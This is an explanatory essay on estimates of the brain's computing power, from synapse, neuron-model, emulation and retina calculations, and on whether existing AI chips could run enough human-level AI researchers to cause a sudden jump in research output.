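# Brain-compute estimates for human research and the prospect of a sudden jump in research output from AI

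## The argument and its terms

A brain-compute estimate is a figure for the computing power that would be enough, with the right software, to do what a human brain does. Roboticists and futurists have made such estimates since at least the 1970s, mainly to guess when computers would be powerful enough for human-level artificial intelligence. Forecasters have since also used them to argue that the world's AI chips could run a research workforce as large as the human one, or far larger. They multiply the figure for one brain by the number of human researchers and compare the result with the chips' total computing power. On this view, once AI can do research at human level, millions of additional researchers could start work almost at once on hardware already in data centers, and science and technology would advance several times faster within a year or two.

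The Pulse's *Human vs AI research effort*, a newsletter item, describes one such forecast. Research effort means the total thinking work that people and AI put into research. The human part grows by about 4% a year. In the forecast, the AI part grows by a factor of 5 to 25 every year even after AI matches human thinking, and a century's worth of technological progress arrives in less than a decade.

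### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. Some number of operations per second is enough, with the right software, to do the thinking that a human brain does.
2. Human research is the work of a known number of brains, so multiplication gives the computing power that human research amounts to.
3. The world's AI chips supply that much computing power or more.
4. AI will come to do research at human level, and running it will take about as much computing power as premise 1 allots to a brain.
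5. Research output, the new knowledge and technology that research effort yields in a given time, rises with research effort.

The conclusion is that research output jumps when premise 4 comes true. A jump here means that yearly research output rises to several times its earlier trend within one or two years. An acceleration over two decades could eventually matter just as much, but it would not count as a jump.

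Each premise needs different evidence. Premise 1 depends on neuroscience and on comparisons between parts of the brain and machines that do similar work, so counts of neurons and synapses come first, followed by estimates based on vision, energy and communication. Counts of researchers and chips test premises 2 and 3. Premise 4 depends on the computing power needed to run actual AI systems, which determines how many AI workers the chips could support. The evidence on premise 5 comes from economists' studies of how output responds when more people do research, and from bottlenecks, which are necessary parts of research, such as slow experiments, that do not speed up when thinking work becomes abundant. Whether the conclusion follows suddenly, gradually or not at all depends on how fast AI improves and spreads. By December 2026 there is also a record of how AI has affected research output so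 far.

Premise 4 matters more than its place in the list suggests, because the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute it takes to run the systems people actually build, while Premise 1 concerns what is possible in principle. The usual unit for such a workforce is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of running AI that does as much research work as one full-time human researcher. A brain-compute estimate serves as a proxy for the compute one researcher-equivalent needs until someone can measure it directly. If the real requirement turned out to be a hundred times the brain estimate, the same compute would support a workforce one hundredth the expected size, even if the estimate were correct for the brain.

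### FLOP/s, tokens and chips

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer holds in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measure an amount of computing, and FLOP/s measure its rate in operations per second. Large quantities are written as powers of ten, so 10^15 is a one followed by fifteen zeros, and 10^16 is ten times as large. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) put the V100, an Nvidia chip that then sold for about $10,000, at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

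Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to store information and move it to the right place in time. A chip that has to wait for data can't use all its FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its connections, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Brain-compute estimates in FLOP/s mostly assume that memory and communication are adequate, so nobody can tell from such an estimate alone which real machine could match a person.

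Today's AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers. Training is the computation that produces such a system by running the network on many examples and adjusting the numbers until the results improve. Inference is the computation that runs the finished system. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* shows that developers divide their chips among research, training and inference, so a chip being used to train next year's model is not available to run this year's AI workers.

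A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. It writes them one at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives an example in which each token takes 20 milliseconds, so a single train of thought can't exceed 50 tokens a second. The same hardware can serve many requests during those 20 milliseconds, and its FLOP/s largely determines how many. Adding chips therefore increases the number of AI workers more easily than their speed. This matters for research because only some problems can be divided neatly among many workers.

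Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts count them in units of one well-known model, the Nvidia H100. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of operations per second on low-precision 8-bit numbers by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Speeds on real workloads can differ from these theoretical peaks. Converting H100-equivalents back into FLOP/s also gives different results depending on the number format, since peak speed usually doubles when the numbers are half as long.

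*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* also puts the brain at around 10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as one H100, so the argument can treat each H100-equivalent as roughly one brain. At its release, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total above 15 million H100-equivalents, which by this conversion matches the raw arithmetic capacity of some 15 million brains. The argument therefore depends on how good the conversion is.

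### Enough, the minimum and "the equivalent"

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts for his study, which he made for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. His preferred method, which starts from neurons and synapses, yields a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses the example of a bridge to explain the difference between "enough" and "required".

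A brain-compute estimate, if it is sound, gives an amount of compute that is enough to do the brain's work, but a more efficient design might need far less. Making such an estimate is like using the only existing bridge across a river to judge whether you have enough bricks to build another. If the bridge is brick, you can count the bricks. If it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you may end up confident that, say, 100,000 bricks is enough. You still won't know how far below that the minimum is, because you have studied one example and have not derived the limits of efficient bridge-building.

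The argument for a jump is stronger if the true minimum lies well below 10^15 FLOP/s, because the same chips could then in principle run more AI researchers. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, expected the gap to be small for at least some tasks, those where the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

However, as Carlsmith himself acknowledges, a compute budget that is enough in principle means only that superintelligent aliens could do the job on our computers. We can infer very little from it about when human engineers will manage to do the same, or how efficiently their first attempts will use compute.

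Many writers speak instead of "the" computing power equivalent to a brain. Carlsmith finds this ill-defined, and the bridge again shows the trouble: asked how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, a sensible person would want to know what the question is for. He sorts the possible meanings into four groups:

- the FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method whatever;
- the FLOP/s needed to perform them in a brain-like way;
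- the FLOP/s needed by a system that some actual process, such as human engineering or machine training, could find;
- various other analogies with computers.

"Brain-like" is very hard to define. Carlsmith gives the example of an old microprocessor, the MOS 6502, running the video game Donkey Kong. The number of FLOP/s needed to play the game the way that chip does depends on whether one imitates every transistor, only the logic gates that the transistors form, or only the adding circuits that the gates form. If there is no single answer for a chip whose design engineers know completely, there is little reason to expect one for the brain.

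For forecasting, Carlsmith leans towards a version of findability, the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to perform these tasks will use. Premise 4 needs the same quantity. Much of the literature instead estimates the FLOP/s that would be enough with ideal software, so the argument has to assume that human engineers will come reasonably close to that ideal.

Matching what the brain accomplishes also differs from simulating its biology. Carlsmith defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is to read a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, write a review as good as an average referee's. Another is to read a description of a complex software problem and produce working code within an hour. A system that did these things would meet the standard whether or not it was conscious or contained anything resembling a neuron. Simulation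 is a much stricter standard, and the compute it requires depends almost entirely on the level of detail. The estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that Carlsmith reviews range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behavior of single molecules. Very large compute estimates for the brain are often estimates for simulation. They count against premise 1 only if there is reason to think the extra detail affects how well the brain performs tasks.

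### Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

The roboticist Hans Moravec was among the first to use such estimates to predict when computers would match the brain. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and arrived at about 10^12 operations per second. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough and the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. By the mid-1980s Moravec was instead scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, which gave 10^13, and he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead of neuron count and got 10^14, which he expected from a $1,000 machine by about 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expressed the same figure as 100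 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and predicted that cheap machines with that power would arrive in the 2020s.

The hardware half of this has held up rather well. Grace (2015) found that a billion FLOP/s cost around $3. Moravec's extrapolated curve gave roughly $1, which is close for a forecast made in the 1990s. By 2020, the V100 in Carlsmith's comparison offered up to ten times Moravec's 1980s target at about the price he had named.

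In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. This was too early. The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023, cost many times $1,000 and delivered around a twentieth of that computing power. Kurzweil also estimated the total for all human brains, which is the step that leads to the present argument. Ten billion brains came to 2 × 10^26 calculations per second, which he expected to cost $1,000 around 2049.

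Kurzweil's 2005 book compared all brains with all computers. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the comparison for the early 2030s, when $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second and the world spends at least $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's new machines then add 10^26 calculations per second, about as much as all living human brains together. Kurzweil placed his "singularity", a profound break in human history, around 2045, when a year's production would exceed human brainpower a billion times over. AI Impacts could find no clear reason why the disruption should wait for a factor of a billion rather than come at parity. The case for a jump differs from Kurzweil's in placing great disruption at parity or soon after.

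The new argument is also more sensitive than the old forecasts to errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. The old forecasts predicted a date, and when computing gets cheaper exponentially, even a large error moves that date only slightly. Kurzweil reckoned that a factor of 100 would shift it by about six years. The new argument estimates how many AI workers a given stock of chips could run, so a hundredfold error about the brain changes the size of that workforce a hundredfold.

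### Hardware without software

The standard objection to this argument is that a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing without software. Kurzweil agreed, calling hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In a 2001 reply quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he expected the software by around 2030, a decade after the hardware. He thought it would come largely from scanning and copying the brain.

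Moravec addressed the objection in the comments published with his 1998 essay. The economist Robin Hanson asked why progress should follow computing power in fields that lacked knowledge more than speed. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, recalled an earlier AI project that had advertised its logical inferences per second but achieved little. Moravec answered that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances of the time, though he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines. He illustrated this with a small model in which 1,000 researchers use ordinary workstations whose power per dollar doubles every year, and each has enough for human-level AI in year 20. If all but ten are dismissed and the savings are spent on supercomputers, the remaining researchers have enough in year 14. But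 Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time, since many advances depend on luck, and therefore on the number of attempts. Hanson replied that the model still lacked a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given mix of machines and researchers yields, and the dispute over premise 5 is largely about the shape of that formula.

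Machine learning has since provided a better reply to the objection. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so at least part of the software problem becomes a question of how much more computing is needed, which one can try to estimate. Carlsmith makes this point but notes that training a system can take far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Enough hardware to run a system can therefore exist long before enough to train it. The amount of training computation also doesn't determine what the trained system will be able to do, a question Carlsmith leaves open. Still, today's language models are software of this kind, and they make it hard to maintain that brain-scale hardware must go unused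 until someone works out how to program it.

The same ratio also supports the argument for a jump. Moravec noted in 1998 that a trained program, unlike a trained person, can be copied, so every copy starts out fully educated. The computation used to train ResNet-152 could have classified a billion pictures. Likewise, a developer with enough chips to train a human-level AI researcher would have enough to run a great many copies of it as soon as training ended. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power exists than a new kind of AI needs, so many copies can run at once. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers the case in which hardware is already cheap and software is the bottleneck. Every year of delay then adds to the stock of machines that could run the program. In Sandberg's notes on their talk, *Why early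 singularities are softer* (2010), the two conclude that a late breakthrough would probably bring faster and less predictable change than an early one.

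## Estimates from neurons and synapses

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power, and the one Carlsmith prefers, is to count the signals passed between neurons and assume a certain number of arithmetic operations for each.

Most of the counting concerns neurons. A human brain has nearly 100 billion of them, or about 10^11. A neuron receives signals through a tree of fine branches called dendrites, and these signals raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along a single long fiber, the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, which are contacts with other neurons. When a spike arrives at a typical synapse, it triggers the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and change the voltage of the neuron on the other side. Neuroscientists often summarize the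 size of that change as one number, the synapse's weight.

Much more than this happens inside a neuron, but a process in a cell can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out the rest. On that basis, Carlsmith estimates the compute needed for ordinary spike signaling, for learning, and for all other signaling between cells. He puts ordinary spike signaling at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and doubts that the other two push the total outside that range.

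### Spikes at synapses

The first sum multiplies the number of synapses by the spikes each one receives per second and by the operations each spike requires:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spike per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The synapse count assumes 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Carlsmith differs most from earlier writers on the firing rate. Several older estimates assumed an average of around 100 spikes a second, a rate that some neurons can exceed. *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (Furber, 2004) assumed a few tens of spikes a second and 10^4 inputs per neuron, which meant processing about 10^16 connections every second. Recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of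 the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire.

Energy sets a firmer limit on firing rates. Spikes use a lot of energy, and in 2003 Lennie calculated from the energy supply of the human cortex that its neurons can average only about 0.16 spikes a second. When he chose every parameter to underestimate the energy a spike uses, the average rose only to 0.94. A rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and a rate of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

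The computation needed per spike is harder to estimate. If a spike only changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the weight of the synapse, one low-precision addition is enough. Most estimates put the precision of a synapse's strength at a few bits, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would do. The upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications. A synapse releases its chemicals only with some probability, and the voltage change it causes builds up and dies away over milliseconds. Sarpeshkar, in a 2010 estimate, allowed 40 FLOP for that time course alone. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought the time course could be summarized with little computation or ignored. A third, Erik De Schutter, considered it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness of synapses in some computationally complex way.

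### Neurons deciding when to fire

Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but neurons usually need computation more often, which roughly cancels the difference. The first estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second or less. A model of a neuron usually has to check whether the neuron fires, and it does this at every time step, often 1,000 times a second or more. Carlsmith therefore makes a second estimate, using 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, and again gets 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

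| Model of a neuron | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial neural network: sum the inputs, apply one simple function | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model: two equations that reproduce many known firing patterns | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model: tracks the flow of different ions through the membrane | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

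The middle row's estimate may be too low. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to copy brains in software, puts the Izhikevich model at 10 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond when run coarsely, but at hundreds or thousands when the simulation needs higher accuracy or finer time steps. At 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, the model needs about as much computation as the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and the middle estimate rises to 10^17.

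Simple models predict the activity of real neurons fairly well in some conditions. In one study, a simple threshold model predicted 90.5% of the spiking of a neuron in a living animal's lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex. In a dish, a model that adds up its input until it reaches a moving threshold predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, and 82% of those of another type. However, in the dish experiments the researchers injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. Nobody can yet record or stimulate all the synapses of one neuron at once. It is also unclear how much a given level of accuracy shows about whether a model is good enough. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a model that predicts the volume and turn-taking of human conversation but can't produce a meaningful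 sentence.

The obvious way to test simple neuron models is to build a whole nervous system out of them and see whether it behaves properly. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. A simulation of it fits easily on one modern chip. Yet according to the 2026 forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most advanced simulation at that time reproduces basic movement but can't learn. So nobody has shown that simple models are adequate even for a worm. This doesn't show that they are inadequate, because researchers still lack much of the data they would need to set the models' parameters.

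Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks don't require a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, and he suspects that most computational neuroscientists with a view agree. He also warns that he did not rigorously try to get a representative sample of experts, and that those who agreed to talk to him were plausibly more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole.

### What happens when an input changes

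Some inputs affect the estimate much more than others. The middle column of the table below is also the estimate in FLOP/s if each event takes one operation.

| Assumption | Events at synapses per second | FLOP/s at 100 FLOP per event |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's inputs | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^15 to 10^17 |
| 1.7 × 10^14 synapses, same firing rates | 1.7 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^15 to 1.7 × 10^16 |
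| Average firing rate of 10 per second | 10^15 to 10^16 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Every synapse updated every millisecond | 10^17 to 10^18 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Every synapse updated every 0.1 ms | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^20 to 10^21 |

The second row uses the 170 trillion synapses given in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, but AI Impacts' range of 180 to 320 trillion would give much the same answer at this level of precision. A firing rate of 10 Hz adds one order of magnitude to the top of the range, but it would require Lennie's energy calculation to be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The inputs also aren't fully independent, since a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron may not have the energy to run them all at a high rate.

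The estimate depends most on whether compute is counted per spike or per time step. Carlsmith assumes that a synapse uses compute only when a spike arrives. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, which raises the estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He regards the extra updates as an engineering inefficiency that the brain's abilities don't depend on. That seems right about what is possible in principle, but it is less reassuring about existing machines, because ordinary AI hardware also uses much of its compute to multiply by zero.

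### What brain emulations need

Brain emulation, which has to copy the brain's internal workings and not just its abilities, shows how much computation the time-step approach requires in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues describe its hardware needs as radically uncertain, because nobody knows which details matter. They worked out two cases as reference points. The less demanding case uses neurons that only add up input and leak some of it away. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen over short periods.

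*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website accompanying the survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that emulating a human brain takes about 10^19 FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory. Its estimate for a mouse brain is 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s and one or two terabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the more detailed case for a human brain at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and attributes 98% of this to synapses. With 170 trillion synapses and the usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds, that is about 8 FLOP per synapse per step. This is well within Carlsmith's allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP per event, so the emulation figure exceeds his because it includes many more events.

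Simulations can avoid most of this computation by updating synapses only when spikes arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues find that this reduces the computation by several orders of magnitude, even when neurons are still updated at every time step. The reduction is smaller in dense networks with high firing rates, and few software tools for graphics chips support the method. The forum post estimates that emulation would take 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s after such reductions, which is within a factor of ten of the top of Carlsmith's range.

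By then the main constraint is memory rather than arithmetic, because the state of every synapse has to stay in fast memory whether or not a spike arrives. The post concludes that one emulation running in real time would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. This figure relies on an appendix that the author describes as mostly written by an AI model, but the main step is easy to check. At 80 gigabytes per chip, one to three petabytes fill 12,500 to 37,500 H100s. The world had an estimated 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 20,000 per emulation, the post calculates that all of them together could have run about 900 emulations. Converting at one H100 per brain would instead give 18 million.

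So if copying a human researcher neuron by neuron were the only way to get an AI researcher, the argument for a jump would fail on present hardware. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. But premise 4 needs only a system that does the same work, and such a system could ignore most of what an emulation has to store.

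### Dendrites and the deep network of a single neuron

Inputs that arrive close together on one branch of a dendrite can reinforce each other, and branches can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. The estimates so far treat dendrites more or less as wires. But if each branch does its own processing, a neuron is more like a small network, and modeling it takes more compute.

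Dario Amodei, then one of Carlsmith's advisers, argued that dendritic computation can't raise the estimate much, because dendrites form a tree. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP, and a nonlinear function (one whose output is not proportional to its input) takes 10. Without dendritic computation, the neuron needs 1,010 FLOP for 1,000 additions and one function. If the inputs are instead grouped into ten branches of 100, each branch applies its own function, and the cell body adds up the results and applies one more, the total is 1,120 FLOP. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even in the extreme case the total rises only about elevenfold.

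This argument works if every input requires compute at every step, but it is weaker under the spike-based budget. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, receives about one spike per millisecond in total, so its synapses need about 1 FLOP per millisecond. Computing a function for each of 100 branches every millisecond would take hundreds of times as much compute. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and replies that most abstract models of dendrites use far fewer branches and that it may be possible to compute the functions less often.

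The best-known evidence that dendrites might take a lot of compute to model comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, whose 2020 preprint Carlsmith examines. They fed random input to the synapses of a detailed biophysical model of one large pyramidal cell in layer 5 of the cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes at each millisecond. A good fit took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. That network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. It scored 0.9911 at distinguishing moments with a spike from moments without one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

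Carlsmith worked out what this network costs to run:

- The first layer takes 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels, or about 5.7 million multiply-and-add operations.
- The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million.
- Together that is roughly 10 million per simulated millisecond. With two FLOP for each, one neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.
- For 10^11 neurons the total is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

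That is 20,000 times the top of his range. At this rate, a single neuron would need 20 million times the 1,000 or so FLOP/s it gets in the simplest synapse budget. A brain would need about two million H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each, so the world's chips could run only a handful of researchers.

Beniaguev and colleagues also tested the neuron without the contribution of its NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage already present. A network with a single layer of 128 units was then enough to model it. The complexity therefore seems to come from this one mechanism rather than from biological detail in general.

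The result may overstate the computation needed to replace what a neuron contributes to the brain. The network had to predict everything the cell model did in response to random input, including its exact voltage, and the brain may depend on much less than that. Carlsmith points out that needing X to predict Y doesn't mean that Y can do whatever X can do. He gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but can't be used to do the supercomputer's arithmetic. Beniaguev and colleagues treated the size of their network as an upper limit, expected that a smaller one might be found, and released their data to help others look for it.

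None of this proves that a neuron's computation is simple. The cell model was a simplification, and a more realistic one might be harder to fit. The researchers proposed trying to teach a real layer 5 neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. If that worked, the very high estimates would become hard to dismiss. Paul Christiano was very skeptical that it would. Carlsmith counts dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in the compute needed to model firing, and Eric Jonas, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, thought they could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude.

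### Learning

Both estimates treat the brain's weights as fixed. That may be fine for a task like tying one's shoes, but research consists largely of learning, over minutes and over years, so the argument for a sudden jump in research output must count the compute used for learning.

Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which stays within the existing range. Most of the learning rules that neuroscientists and engineers have written down need little compute. Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network. Benna and Fusi's model gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones, and it may multiply the compute by 2 to 30.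 Rules that take into account how the effect of one change depends on the others need much more compute, but nobody Carlsmith spoke to argued that the brain uses them.

Many of the physical changes are also slow. Over two weeks, an adult mouse loses and grows only 3% to 5% of its dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit. These events are so rare that even if each took a great many operations to model, the total would be small next to 10^14 spikes a second.

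Konrad Kording disagreed with counting only synapses. He suggested that the brain may also be tuning its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of the cell, and there are considerably more channels than synapses. Eve Marder objected to separating fast and slow processes, which she thinks reflects the limits of experiments and models more than it reflects the brain. If slow processes interact constantly with fast ones, a model may have to update the slow ones just as often.

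Recent work on emulation hasn't closed this gap. Both cases that Zanichelli and colleagues calculated leave out long-term changes at synapses, so the resulting emulations couldn't form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats the rules for these changes as the critical unknown. It points out that antidepressants, lack of sleep and a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme all affect how people learn or think, which suggests that molecular details matter. These details certainly matter for copying a particular person, but it is less clear that they affect the number of operations, since changing a few parameters in a rule that takes little compute might capture a drug's effect.

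### Hormones, glia and electric fields

Neurons also communicate by means other than spikes at synapses, and other cells may take part. Carlsmith accepts that some of these signals matter to what the brain does, but he judges that they would not add much to an estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, mainly because they are slower, less precise or rarer.

Neuropeptides, for example, can change how entire circuits behave, but they take little computation to model because they are released rarely and carry the same signal to a whole group of neurons. They are relatively large molecules, such as the hormone oxytocin, that drift through the space between cells. A neuron may need to spike about 400 times to release one packet of them.

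It is less clear whether estimates need to include glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, not ten times as numerous as researchers used to think, but some do more than support neurons. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working and then trigger a change in behavior. A human astrocyte may contact about two million synapses. But a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia don't do most of the processing. If each glial cell needed as much compute as a neuron, including glia would roughly double the total, and Kording thought a factor of two hardly mattered given the other uncertainties.

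Electric fields from groups of active neurons shift the voltage of neighboring neurons by less than 0.5 millivolts, but a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire. The effect of these fields may well be lost in the noise of a living brain.

Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly from one cell to the next, fit Carlsmith's argument least well. They are faster than chemical synapses and just as precise. Chris Eliasmith told him that they can be modeled as connections that update at every time step. If each step is a millisecond and chemical synapses receive one spike a second, electrical synapses would update 1,000 times as often, so they would have to be about 1,000 times rarer to avoid taking up most of the compute. They seem to be much rarer, but Carlsmith has no figure, and he sets them aside mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

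### Reasons for a lower figure

Carlsmith argues that the many ways the estimate could be too low aren't independent, so their number alone doesn't make it likely that at least one of them is right. If neurons don't do anything complicated in their dendrites, they probably don't do anything complicated at their synapses either. There are also several ways the estimate could be too high, and on balance he finds these more persuasive.

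Single neurons may be the wrong thing to count. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to make up for it by having many of them represent the same quantity. One study suggests that the joint activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. A computer doesn't have this noise to average out, so it might be able to track about ten variables instead of thousands of cells. Carlsmith thought this could lower the estimate a great deal, and he put it at the top of his list for further work.

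Applying the same method to a computer chip suggests how far off it could be. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Neurons aren't transistors, though, and if the brain computes at a smaller scale than neurons and synapses, the method's estimate could instead be too low.

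The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers don't face. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, lists limits on the brain's volume and energy, the need to grow and maintain it, the size of the genome, the brain's slow and unreliable parts, and evolution's inability to start again with a new design. A system without those limits might do the same work with fewer operations, though we can't tell from the list how many fewer.

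An AI that does research might not need to match the whole brain. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and a few people born without one reportedly have more or less normal intelligence. Carlsmith includes the cerebellum because his estimate covers everything a brain can do, including surgery and calligraphy. An estimate for research alone could perhaps leave much of it out. That would lower the estimate based on neurons by up to a factor of five, but would probably lower the one based on synapses much less, since most neurons in the cerebellum have comparatively few synapses.

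## Estimates from vision, energy and communication

Counting spikes doesn't show how much arithmetic to assign to each one, and nobody can settle that without a working model of the brain. Some researchers avoid the question by starting with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scaling up the compute used for that job to estimate the whole brain. Others start from the brain's energy supply or the amount of information it moves around. These methods rely on partly different facts from the estimate based on neurons and synapses, so they offer some check on whether 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is badly wrong.

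### The retina

The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and neuroscientists understand it better than almost any other circuit. Light-sensitive cells feed several layers of other neurons, and the last layer, about a million ganglion cells, sends its axons down the optic nerve to the brain. According to Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, each ganglion cell signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

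1,000,000 cells × 100 calculations × 10 times per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 calculations per second. That is only 1,000 calculations per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

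The multiplier from the retina to the whole brain is itself uncertain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Comparing by weight gives a multiplier of 4,000 to 100,000, because published retina weights range from 0.02 to 0.4 grams. With multipliers from 10^3 to 10^6, Carlsmith gets 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

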